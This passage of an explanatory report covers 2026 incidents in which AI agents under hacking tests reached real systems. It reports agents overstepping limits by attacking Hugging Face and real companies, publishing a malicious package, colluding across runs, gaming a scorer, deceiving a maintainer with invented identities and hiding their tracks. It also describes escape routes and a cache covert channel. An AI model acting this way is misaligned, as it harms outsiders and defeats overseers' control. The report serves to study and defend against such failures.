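| The models had a limited budget and no human help | The results may understate what a well-funded attacker could do with them |

The missing Windows protections are a particular problem for evaluators, because the nested virtual machines that make a dangerous test safer to run also made the target easier to attack in this case. Dedicated physical machines could run those protections normally, but evaluators would have to buy and reset more hardware.

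If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same starting access, the comparison between the models is more reliable than any estimate of how they would perform against a real company. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation inside Zero Energy and run separate tests that start outside and inside the network.

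## Summer 2026: tests that reached real systems

Zero Energy had no internet connection, but several tests earlier in the year did. Between July 21 and August 4, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI disclosed that models under test had attacked real organisations and people. The three had made different assumptions about the network. OpenAI blocked direct internet connections and assumed its agents had no other route. Anthropic used tests built by a contractor, Irregular, and both companies believed the tests were offline. AISI allowed internet access and expected models to use it only for downloading tools.

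### The package mirror as a way out

The other route was the Artifactory mirror. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents were misusing the mirror two months before they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets:

- On May 8, an agent in a training run needed files from links it could not open. It tried to make the mirror fetch them, without success. On May 12, another agent left a note in the mirror asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, which turned the mirror into a message board.
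- On May 26, agents reached the internet through the mirror. At about the same time, an OpenAI team noticed activity on the message board and some of the forbidden internet access.
- On June 26, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the mirror. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced it to the test and saw that agents were using the mirror as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.
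- Late on July 4, the agents' activity overloaded the mirror and put it out of service. On July 5, responders discovered the administrator-level break-in.

OpenAI has acknowledged that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. The alert on June 27 was probably easy to play down because it came from a hacking test, in which agents are supposed to attack a practice target. But the responders could already see that the agents had moved on to OpenAI's own systems. If a rule set before the run had said that any attack on the test's infrastructure ends the test, the on-call staff would not have had to decide whether to stop it.

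OpenAI then rebuilt the mirror, blocked the route agents had used to become administrators, and stopped giving new runs the shared login. It restarted its hacking tests on July 7. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that agents had been cooperating, and the rebuilt mirror still linked the sandboxes to the internet, which made flaws in it dangerous. By July 8, agents were online again, and they then exploited another unknown flaw in the mirror.

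Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later examined the agents' messages and reasoning at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Between July 11 and 13, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, and that the agents also compromised credentials on four other platforms.

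Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, and it had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realized it was involved. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, agents set off another alert by interfering with OpenAI's infrastructure. The investigation found Hugging Face credentials on July 20, and Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. OpenAI disclosed its role the next day. It says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

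### Tests that were online by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests for runs in which Claude had reached the internet. The review began on July 23 and found three cases within a day, all in capture-the-flag tests from Irregular. The prompts described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so Claude did not have to break out to reach the internet. Anthropic attributes the misconfiguration to a misunderstanding between it and Irregular. An OpenAI model had also reached the internet in Irregular's tests without having to break out, and OpenAI (2026) published an account on August 4.

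| Model under test | What it attacked | Harm found | How it treated the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | A real company that shared the fictional target's name | It took credentials, downloaded user data and deleted records | It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Any system that installed a malicious package it had published on PyPI, the public source of Python software | 15 systems ran the package within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one to enter a security company's database | It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation |
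| An internal Anthropic research model | One company's application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | It broke into the application | It stopped after concluding that the target was real |
| An OpenAI model | A real website that shared the fictional target's name | It found and used credentials for the site; Irregular found no effect on anyone else | It apparently took the site for part of the simulation |

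The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* reports that, like the evaluators, none of the affected organisations had detected the activity, and that Anthropic had still not reached one of them when it published its account on July 30. The earliest of the three cases dated from April, so an attack could sit unread in the records for months. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic concedes that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It could have found the open connection by testing every route out before the first run, or by watching the logs during a run.

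### Names that belong to nobody

Two of the attacks began with a domain name. A computer finds a website by looking up its name in the domain name system, a worldwide directory that returns a numerical address. An evaluator who invents a delivery company and gives it an ordinary-looking domain may pick one that somebody already owns or later buys. In a sealed test, this does not matter, because a private directory inside the test matches the name to the practice machine's address. If the test is online and the practice machine is down, the same name can lead to the real company. Much the same happened in the four Opus 4.7 runs, where Claude had trouble reaching its simulated target and then found the real company on the internet.

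In 1999, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, reserved several name endings for such uses, including .test, .example and .invalid. Nobody can buy a domain with one of these endings, so the public directory has no address to return. If the evaluator calls the company's site "delivery.test", the private directory still leads the agent to the practice machine, but a lookup on the open internet fails.

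Numerical addresses need the same care, because an agent can contact an address without looking up a name. Some ranges, such as addresses beginning with 10, are reserved for private networks, and public internet routers do not carry traffic to them. Other ranges are set aside for examples in documentation. An evaluator who uses private addresses must still isolate the test from the office network, which may use the same addresses for real machines.

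Reserved names are less realistic, since an ending like .test shows the model that it is being tested. An evaluator who wants a believable name can buy an ordinary domain, keep paying for it and not point it at any server. Either measure would have prevented the confusion over the two company names, but a closed network was needed to stop Mythos 5, which used the real package source, and the research model, which looked for other targets when it could not reach its own.

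### Searching 481 million transcripts

Anthropic based its July account on 141,006 test runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. To publish quickly, it had relied on a search by AI agents. In August, while collecting transcripts for an outside review by METR, staff found transcripts from another set of runs with internet access that the search had missed. This set contained a fourth case, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task. That test also came from Irregular.

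Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. Software first looked for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four cases Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. The Next Web's headline, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, gives the mistaken impression that this search uncovered them.

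The first search was weak because it depended on people's judgment of which runs could have been online, and the incidents had happened because people got that wrong. The second search did not depend on that judgment, so its result is much more reassuring, but it still relied on Claude to recognise misconduct by other Claude models. Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, and these missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's insistence that it was in a simulation persuaded them too. The second search did catch that case, but Anthropic already knew about it, so catching it again does little to show how many unknown cases a persuaded reviewer might miss.

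### A connection left open on purpose

AISI's agents could get online without a flaw or a mistake. The institute was comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs with seven models. The agents had to break into three connected simulated networks and retrieve a flag. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks they could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explain how they could use the internet.

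In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or services. The most serious were part of a Mythos 5 agent's attempt to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

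Agents also helped one another across runs that were supposed to be independent, as they had at OpenAI. One left public messages on the code-hosting site GitHub offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol took both of its actions in a single run. It used an access token that another company's agent had left in public, and it exposed a server carrying attack code to the internet. The server's setup did not work, and there is no evidence that it affected anyone.

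The activity began on July 25. On July 28, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from, and staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. AISI found no resulting harm, but in several cases it attributes this to attentive people rather than to any technical barrier. No agent tried to break out of its virtual machine.

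### Careless environments or reckless models

In July, Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. The evaluators had told Claude it had no internet access and asked it to break into something, so it arguably had reason to treat whatever it found as part of the exercise.

*Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that online critics thought AISI obviously should not have given the models open internet access, especially after the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI had disclosed four days before AISI's runs began. Others objected to talk of "rogue" AI, since a model given a hacking task can be expected to hack. Willison described AISI itself as having "accidentally attacked other companies". The security expert Bruce Schneier viewed AISI more favourably. It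 had published some of its prompts, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, and without the prompts outsiders can't judge how far the instructions invited the models' behaviour.

In September, Anthropic withdrew much of its first explanation and said it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from what Claude wrote. It now faulted the models for biased reasoning, meaning that they interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and for recklessness, meaning that they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

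The main evidence comes from experiments on the Mythos 5 transcript. Researchers restarted the model at various points after editing what it had seen. Clearer signs that the systems were real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed individual tool results to fresh copies of the model, without the earlier conversation, and the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic takes this as a sign of bias, but the copies had also not seen the evaluators' false statement that the internet was off, which may explain some of the difference. The editing experiment is stronger evidence of bias, because the model kept attacking even while admitting that somebody might get hurt.

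Results for the other two models Anthropic studied closely were more mixed. Opus 4.7 attacked a company it had identified as real, but did so much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A prompt listing the permitted targets might therefore have prevented most of the damage. The research model looked like the success story in July because it stopped by itself. However, it usually kept going when Anthropic reran it, so the good outcome may have been luck.

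Confusion explains very little of the attack on Hugging Face. METR found that agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One noted that "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." More than 90% of the agents active on the message board joined in anyway. A search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did so. A few agents showed restraint. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset because it considered this social engineering, though it had found the credentials that helped start the attack.

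OpenAI's test also gave the agents a strong incentive to cheat. No model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. METR reports that agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, which led them to the mirror and to one another. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the flags. They wrongly believed that the scoring program would check how they had obtained them, so they tried to learn how it worked and fool it. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for this purpose, whereas OpenAI and Hugging Face emphasise the theft of solutions. In METR's sample of 100 agents that joined at the peak, 97 wanted information about the scorer and 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts, so the two accounts overlap a good deal.

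OpenAI chose the dates METR's investigators could examine and could remove confidential details from their report, although METR says the report marks every removal important to its conclusions. The team had six days on site and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so it left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR found that Sol's summaries could be too charitable to the agents. The exact counts are therefore less reliable than the conclusion that many agents knew they were out of bounds, which the agents' own words support.

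AISI's runs come closest to a fair comparison between models because all seven models faced the same two ranges with internet access. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. The other five models took none in 44 runs. The environment alone can't explain the difference, although some of the five may have been less capable rather than better behaved. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, but agents misbehaved in some runs where they had all the instructions they needed.

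Carelessly built training environments can also help produce reckless models. When OpenAI reviewed the training of the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, it found tasks in which the model had earned rewards by probing systems it was not meant to touch, and the model did this more often as training went on. Anthropic tested the idea directly by training a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the resulting model attacked outside systems and tried to break out of its sandbox. The model had behaved much better before that training.

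Both explanations are right, but they matter for different decisions. A closed network would have protected outsiders in all of these cases, whatever the models were inclined to do, so the evaluators bear responsibility for the harm. The models' conduct determines how much damage follows when a network is left open by mistake, and it has improved somewhat. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about how well a simulation predicts behaviour on real systems, but even 30% is far too high for evaluators to rely on a model's restraint.

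## Separate review of network access, August and September 2026

Evaluators who can't rely on a model to restrain itself have to decide what it can contact before they run it. At OpenAI, deciding to run a model had often also determined what it could contact, because many workloads started with the shared login for the package mirror.

In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began network review, which means deciding what a workload may contact separately from deciding whether it may run. A team can then get permission to run a hacking test without getting access to the mirror.

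OpenAI's earlier post *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* describes a network that refused outgoing connections by default and listed the exceptions. Engineers kept the list short by using private links, which connect to other services without crossing the public internet. They also worked on the sandbox itself, and The Stack, a technology news site, reports that the OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj gave a public talk in favour of microVMs on July 1. Neither the network rules nor the sandbox work settled what the permitted services could themselves contact.

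### Restarting one workload at a time

OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on July 20 and started closing connections the same day. According to its technical report, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, required a microVM for every workload in the research environment and at first blocked all outgoing connections from those workloads. It cut off the Artifactory mirror and later removed it from the environment. It also deleted the private links to WebCache, the service that supplied web pages.

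OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a pause on frontier model runs in the research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI restored code execution fairly quickly, through a more restricted route, and then reviewed each workload to decide whether it could safely resume. Some restarted under the new controls, and others needed further changes first. When code execution and internet access are separate permissions, a task that needs only Python does not have to wait for a decision about the web.

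The requirements also depend on the model. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, then unreleased. One way to reach that level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter controls, including restricted network and tool access. On August 18, a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

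OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had "incurred great cost". Outside experts told Fortune that computing for the investigation had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, not counting the delay to research.

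OpenAI's technical report gives no criteria for approving a workload's network access and does not identify who decides, so outsiders cannot judge how strict the review is or whether a team in a hurry can bypass it.

### One approved destination, two ways out

A small invented example shows what a reviewer has to look for. A research cluster has a sandbox, a package mirror and a logging service. The sandbox's allowlist has one entry, the mirror. The mirror downloads packages that it doesn't yet hold and reports each download to the logging service, which alerts staff through an outside messaging company. These connections form a graph, in which an arrow means that one system can open a connection to another:

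- sandbox → package mirror
- package mirror → internet
- package mirror → logging service
- logging service → internet

To find everything the agent might contact, the reviewer starts at the sandbox and follows its arrows, which lead only to the mirror. The next round follows the mirror's arrows to the logging service and the internet. The reviewer continues until a round adds no new systems. An allowlist covers only the first round, and the systems added in later rounds make up the agent's transitive access.

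The later rounds matter because a permitted service may have flaws. As GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) explains, an agent that takes over a service on its allowlist also gains that service's connections. A reviewer of hacking tests should assume that an agent can take over every service in its path. This is pessimistic, but in July agents found unknown flaws in a mirror whose code was not public.

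The example has two ways out, one directly from the mirror and one through the logging service. An engineer could block the mirror's internet connection and confirm that the mirror can no longer fetch an outside page, while the path through the logging service stayed open.

GitLab also recommends measures that make a connection safer without removing it. The mirror can refuse requests to its administrative functions, which a program that only downloads files never needs. A firewall can let the mirror contact only the public package sources it serves. Staff can monitor the mirror closely, because its normal traffic varies so little that a long connection or a large upload stands out. These measures would help, but public package sources also accept uploads. Claude Mythos 5 did its damage by publishing a package on PyPI, so a mirror that could contact only PyPI might still let an agent harm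 outsiders.

### The controls OpenAI added

OpenAI's new architecture assumes that an agent may take over any single workload, service or machine. The table shows how the architecture's main network controls apply to the example.

| Connection | OpenAI's control | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox to internet | Separate network rules at the sandbox and in the surrounding cluster | A direct connection stays closed if one set of rules fails |
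| Mirror to internet | No direct or transitive internet access for high-risk work | Removes the shorter path |
| Mirror to logging service | Limits on alternative paths through shared services | Removes the longer path |
| Logging service to internet | A short list of approved destinations across the research clusters | Removes the longer path at a second point |
| Any new connection | Network rules that workloads and compromised services cannot change | Keeps an agent from restoring a path |

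The example leaves out the host, the machine that runs the sandbox, which has its own connections. OpenAI now requires high-risk or untrusted code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines, to make it harder for an agent to reach the host. The network rules have to hold even if this isolation fails. On July 9, an agent took control of the virtual machine around its test sandbox and tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked that connection but did not close the mirror's own route, which the agent then used to get out.

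The last row of the table also responds to an incident. On July 19, agents that had gained administrator rights over a cluster created load balancers, which direct incoming traffic to servers. This may have exposed a small part of OpenAI's internal infrastructure to the internet. Removing a connection achieves little if an agent can become an administrator and create another, so no system that the agent might take over should be able to change the network boundary.

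High-risk workloads can still use a service that supplies stored copies of web content, if a particular workflow needs it. Other research workloads can also use that service to fetch live pages, but only with approval case by case. (In October, OpenAI stopped giving frontier training any live internet access, as Engadget reports.)

The graph shows a possible weakness. If the same copy of the service supplies stored pages to a hacking test and live pages to another project, it must be connected to the internet, and an agent that took over the service could use that connection despite the rule against it. Running two separate copies, with only the one that supplies live pages connected to the internet, would remove this path. OpenAI's description doesn't make clear which arrangement it chose.

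A graph also goes out of date as the network changes. OpenAI warns that gaps can result from several apparently unrelated changes over days or weeks. For example, if a colleague connects the logging service to an outside dashboard, the sandbox regains a route out even though nobody has changed its allowlist. OpenAI is therefore building tools that use its own models to continually test whether the boundaries hold.

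### When two layers are really one

OpenAI's two layers of network control should protect much better than one, as long as they do not fail for the same reason. An example with invented numbers shows how much this condition matters.

Suppose each layer fails in 1 of every 100 runs. The chance that both fail is the chance that the first fails multiplied by the chance that the second fails when the first has failed. If the failures are independent, the second layer's chance of failing is still 1 in 100, so both fail together in 1 of every 10,000 runs.

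Now suppose that both layers read their rules from the same settings file, and that half of each layer's failures come from bad entries in this file, which open both layers at once. When the first layer fails, the second then fails about half the time, so both fail in about 1 in 200 runs. Over 10,000 runs, that is about 50 breaches instead of one.

Each layer still fails in only 1 of every 100 runs, so an engineer who tested them separately would find nothing wrong. Better software in each layer would hardly help, because the settings file would still cause all 50 breaches even if engineers eliminated every other failure. A third layer that used the same file would not prevent any of them.

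A shared administrator account can cause the same problem as a shared settings file. OpenAI sensibly puts one layer at the sandbox and the other in the cluster's infrastructure, but the layers are independent only if an agent that gains control of one cannot change the other.

Real failures are also less regular than the calculation assumes, because agents look for flaws and can pass on what they find, as METR documented at OpenAI. Once one agent finds a flaw, hundreds of other runs may use it within hours, so a low failure rate per run is not very reassuring.

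### When a run has to stop

Network controls can fail without anyone noticing, so OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text. They pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's tool calls, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events.

OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags a concern. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. These teams then have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

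This rule changes what happens when people are unsure whether an alarm is real. On June 27, the on-call staff knew that agents were using the mirror as a route through the network, but let the test continue. Under the new rule, they would have needed proof that the alarm was false before letting it continue.

If each step took the full 30 minutes, an agent could still keep going for an hour. Fifteen systems ran the malicious package from PyPI in about that time. The rule also depends on being able to stop a run promptly. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access* reports that when another model got online in September, a reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes, but the automatic stop failed and someone took more than two hours to end the run by hand.

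OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. The company made this judgment in hindsight, but a day's warning would have given staff a good chance to prevent the break-in.

OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, the monitoring covers every use with tools. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the cost of the inference compute being monitored (the computing that models use to produce output), not to the cost of all the company's computing. A test that used $100,000 of inference compute would therefore cost about $20,000 more, but the share varies widely between workloads. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, a spokesperson told The Register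 that the figure reflects internal research.

### Anthropic's measures and its terms for evaluators

Anthropic had started tightening its internal network before the summer. A security effort that began in April temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic says the results include computing clusters that block all outgoing traffic by default and the retirement of shared internal services. It also says it overlooked evaluations in this effort, especially those run by other organisations.

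After the July disclosures, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It moved its high-risk internal tests to stronger sandboxes and assigned unreleased models to look for weaknesses in the virtualization software. It also reviewed transcripts from recent internal tests. In tests run inside Anthropic's sandbox tools, the review found no model that had broken through the boundary to outside resources. It found several misconfigurations that models had used, but none had led to a break-in elsewhere.

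Anthropic also built a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes its environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets online. The classifier blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This is faster than waiting for staff to assess an alarm, but a false alarm wastes a whole run.

Anthropic modified the classifier for use in training, because a model that earned less reward whenever the classifier caught it might learn to avoid detection. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Most had resumed by August 31, but some were still waiting for human review or an updated classifier.

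Outside evaluators now work under terms that apply whenever they run hacking tests on unreleased Anthropic models with reduced safeguards:

- The test runs in a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default. The only outside connection goes to the model's own service, and the keys for that service stay outside the sandbox.
- Before the test, the model itself looks for weaknesses in the sandbox. It first examines the configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, the internet is off, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds the first.
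- The evaluator confirms that every challenge has a solution, because agents often go looking elsewhere when a target is offline or a task is impossible.
- The prompt lists the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries. It gives the boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and does not claim that there is no access.
- A monitor that knows the limits of the exercise watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model exceeds those limits, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run.

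If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator first work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its permitted scope. Anthropic has restarted outside tests on these terms and says it follows them internally.

The terms address what went wrong in Irregular's tests. The wording of the prompt matters as well as the check for open connections, because an instruction to stay off the internet still applies after the model finds a connection.

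The terms require someone to verify the network configuration before every evaluation but, surprisingly, do not specify who. Presumably the evaluator does it, since it performs the other checks. But the open connection in July came from a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, so the two sides ought to put in writing who is responsible.

The permitted connection to the model's service also needs review, because the service may have its own search tool. Inspect calls the model from outside the sandbox, so an evaluator who uses Inspect can close this connection too, but still has to turn off the search tool.

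OpenAI has been less specific about outside testers. On August 4, it said it would review how it assesses their requests for internet access or reduced safeguards, and its expectations for isolation, credentials and stopping a test. On August 7, it promised to recommend security controls to them.

### A read-only store of packages

Some critics thought OpenAI should never have given its agents a package mirror. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the security company LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the mirror was "entirely unnecessary". He proposed that an agent request a package from a human operator or another agent outside the sandbox, who would put it in a location the first agent could read but not write to.

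In the example, this removes the arrow from the sandbox to the mirror, which closes both ways out. If the store is a disk that the sandbox can read, the agent has no mirror to attack and nowhere to leave notes for other agents. Malicious packages can still get in, but they have no connection for sending anything out.

*Agent Sandboxing*, by OpenHands, a company that sells sandboxed coding agents, suggests a less drastic change. Developers would keep an internal mirror but fill it with only the packages they need and block its outbound connections. This is easier to fit into existing tools, but the mirror is a complex program that agents can still reach. They could take it over or use it to exchange messages, as they did at OpenAI, although neither would get them online if the firewall held. OpenHands acknowledges that someone has to keep the packages up to date.

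People who run large research environments see more serious difficulties. In a September post, an anonymous OpenAI security engineer explained that training needs many resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments. If 2,000 researchers each needed one unplanned package a week and an operator spent ten minutes checking each request, the checks would take about 333 hours a week, or the work of eight or nine full-time staff. A large laboratory could pay for those staff, but the delay is a bigger problem because thousands of agents may be working at once, often at night, and each would have to wait for an answer.

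Preparing the store before the run avoids the wait, but an agent will sometimes need a package that nobody anticipated. OpenAI found that the models behind the Hugging Face attack were especially likely to probe their surroundings when the expected tools were missing or broken. A store that lacks needed packages could therefore encourage the probing it is supposed to contain. Evaluators can reduce this risk by first running a known solution to each task inside the sealed sandbox and removing any task whose solution fails because a package is missing.

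Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, raised a different objection in an interview with Fortune. Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA* quotes him as saying that if data centres were cut off from the internet, research teams would practically have to live in them, in Iowa or elsewhere. That is a strong argument against disconnecting a whole data centre. With a read-only store, however, only the sandbox has to be offline, and researchers can still control the experiment from their offices.

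Keirstead also said that data diodes, which let data through in only one direction, are standard practice in high-security tests. A diode could carry packages into a sealed laboratory, but if the model runs outside the laboratory, the test needs traffic in both directions.

The critics have the better argument when a hacking test has a fixed set of tasks. The evaluator can learn in advance what each task needs, and the model may be good enough to break into any service that supplies it. OpenAI seems to have reached a similar view of its Artifactory mirror, which it removed from its research environment. The critics' argument is weaker for open-ended research, where the model may need to learn how to choose and install unfamiliar software.

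Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, argues that some models need controlled access to realistic online environments, possibly including the internet itself. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports his view that evaluators can measure a model's abilities only under conditions close to the real threat. Irregular sells such tests, and its mistakes left several online, so it has an interest in the answer, but the point about realism is fair. The need for realism does not justify connecting a package mirror to the internet, because a library installed from a disk works the same as one downloaded from the web. A live connection adds realism mainly when the test measures how an attacker uses outside services, such as rented servers or public code sites. AISI's runs in July showed how easily such a test can involve people who never agreed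 to take part.

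## Training and testing without the live internet, since September 2026

On September 20, 2026, a research model that OpenAI meant to keep offline reached the internet during training. Its task, a harmless one, was to identify the author of a blog post from a set of clues. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados*, the model's search tool returned nothing useful, and it failed to reach public search engines directly. It then found another route to the internet and sent its questions to a public chatbot.

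OpenAI had misconfigured the name service, the directory that machines need to find each other even on a sealed network. The service passed lookups on to outside servers. The filters on web traffic worked, but nothing filtered the lookups.

Clubic reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised a highest-priority alert less than 12 minutes after the chatbot's first reply, and a reviewer took it up three minutes later. The automatic stop failed, and the model carried on for nearly two and a half hours until someone ended the run by hand. The rule OpenAI had announced in August gave staff 30 minutes to prove such an alert false or pause the activity, so the run should have ended well over an hour earlier even without the automatic stop.

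The monitoring worked well. OpenAI had also replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face attack through its new monitors. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that they raised an alert at the point about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. However, an early alert is of limited use if nobody can stop the run.

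OpenAI abandoned training that model and paused the training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days. It blocked the route at two independent layers and limited name lookups to approved domains and record types. It also worked on stopping runs faster. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), by November OpenAI's systems stopped work automatically when monitoring detected that a model had reached the internet. By then they could also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of the order, not counting the time it takes to notice the problem.

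### A stored copy of the web

OpenAI announced on October 23, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, that it trains its most capable models without live internet access and does most of its testing the same way. The models instead use what the company calls an "offline world". In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI says the September model found a way outside the offline world, so the pause strengthened an arrangement that already existed.

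The offline world is a very large collection of web pages that OpenAI copied and indexed in advance. The index records which pages contain which words, so a model can search them without contacting a search engine. When the model opens a result, its browser loads the stored copy. A link on that page works only if the collection also holds the page it leads to. A model learning to do the repair agent's job could search for an error message, read an old forum thread about it, open the library's manual and try the suggested fix, but it could not post a new question on the forum.

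Agents in the offline world keep their browsers, code environments and tools for clicking and typing as a person would. According to Engadget, they can communicate only with authorized agents. OpenAI has a commercial reason to preserve this kind of practice because it offers agents such as Dots, which browse the web and use apps for customers.

Even small gaps in the collection can make a long task impossible to complete. If the collection holds 95% of the pages a researcher might want, and the missing ones fall at random, a question that depends on five particular pages is answerable about 77% of the time, and one that depends on ten is answerable only about 60% of the time. Like missing packages, missing pages can prompt a model to look for a way out of the sandbox, so checking that the collection contains the answer matters for safety as well as fair scoring.

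Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI reduced its offline environment's outside connections after the Hugging Face attack but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. Staff use metrics to follow a run, logs to find out afterwards what a model did, and authentication to check that a person or program is entitled to access. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that OpenAI considers complete isolation unfeasible for now because some monitoring and testing still depends on outside connections.

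### Setting models against the walls

During the pause, OpenAI built isolated copies of its research infrastructure and had teams of agents attack them to find ways out. The agents ran on some of its most capable models, including the then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra Cyber. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* describes three goals: to reach the live internet, to cross an internal security boundary, and to exchange information with agents they were walled off from.

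OpenAI made the attack easier than normal. It gave the agents the infrastructure's source code, configuration details and documents describing possible weaknesses. In some tests, it assumed the inner defences had already failed, so it started an agent outside its sandbox, past the monitors and in full control of the host machine, and checked whether the agent could get online. The campaign used hundreds of billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write.

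The agents found and combined previously unknown flaws to escape from virtual machines, and they moved from one internal system to another. They also found flaws in "almost every one" of the services OpenAI had kept connected, which gave them limited forms of internet access.

The agents also exchanged secrets between separate virtual machines that had no network link or shared files. The two machines ran on the same processor and shared its cache, a small, fast memory. One agent sent data by changing what the cache held, and the other received it by measuring how long its own reads took. Lampson described a similar covert channel in 1973 that used a shared disk.

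The cache channel needs two cooperating agents, so it can't be used to steal secrets from a program that isn't taking part. This makes it less alarming than it sounded in some headlines. The agents found three other channels, through shared storage, competition for processor time, and a store of security certificates in the offline web. In most of these tests, OpenAI had told the agents where to look or how to signal, and most of the channels were slow and hard to use. Running the two agents on separate physical machines would close the cache channel, but it would require a great deal of hardware in an environment that runs thousands of agents.

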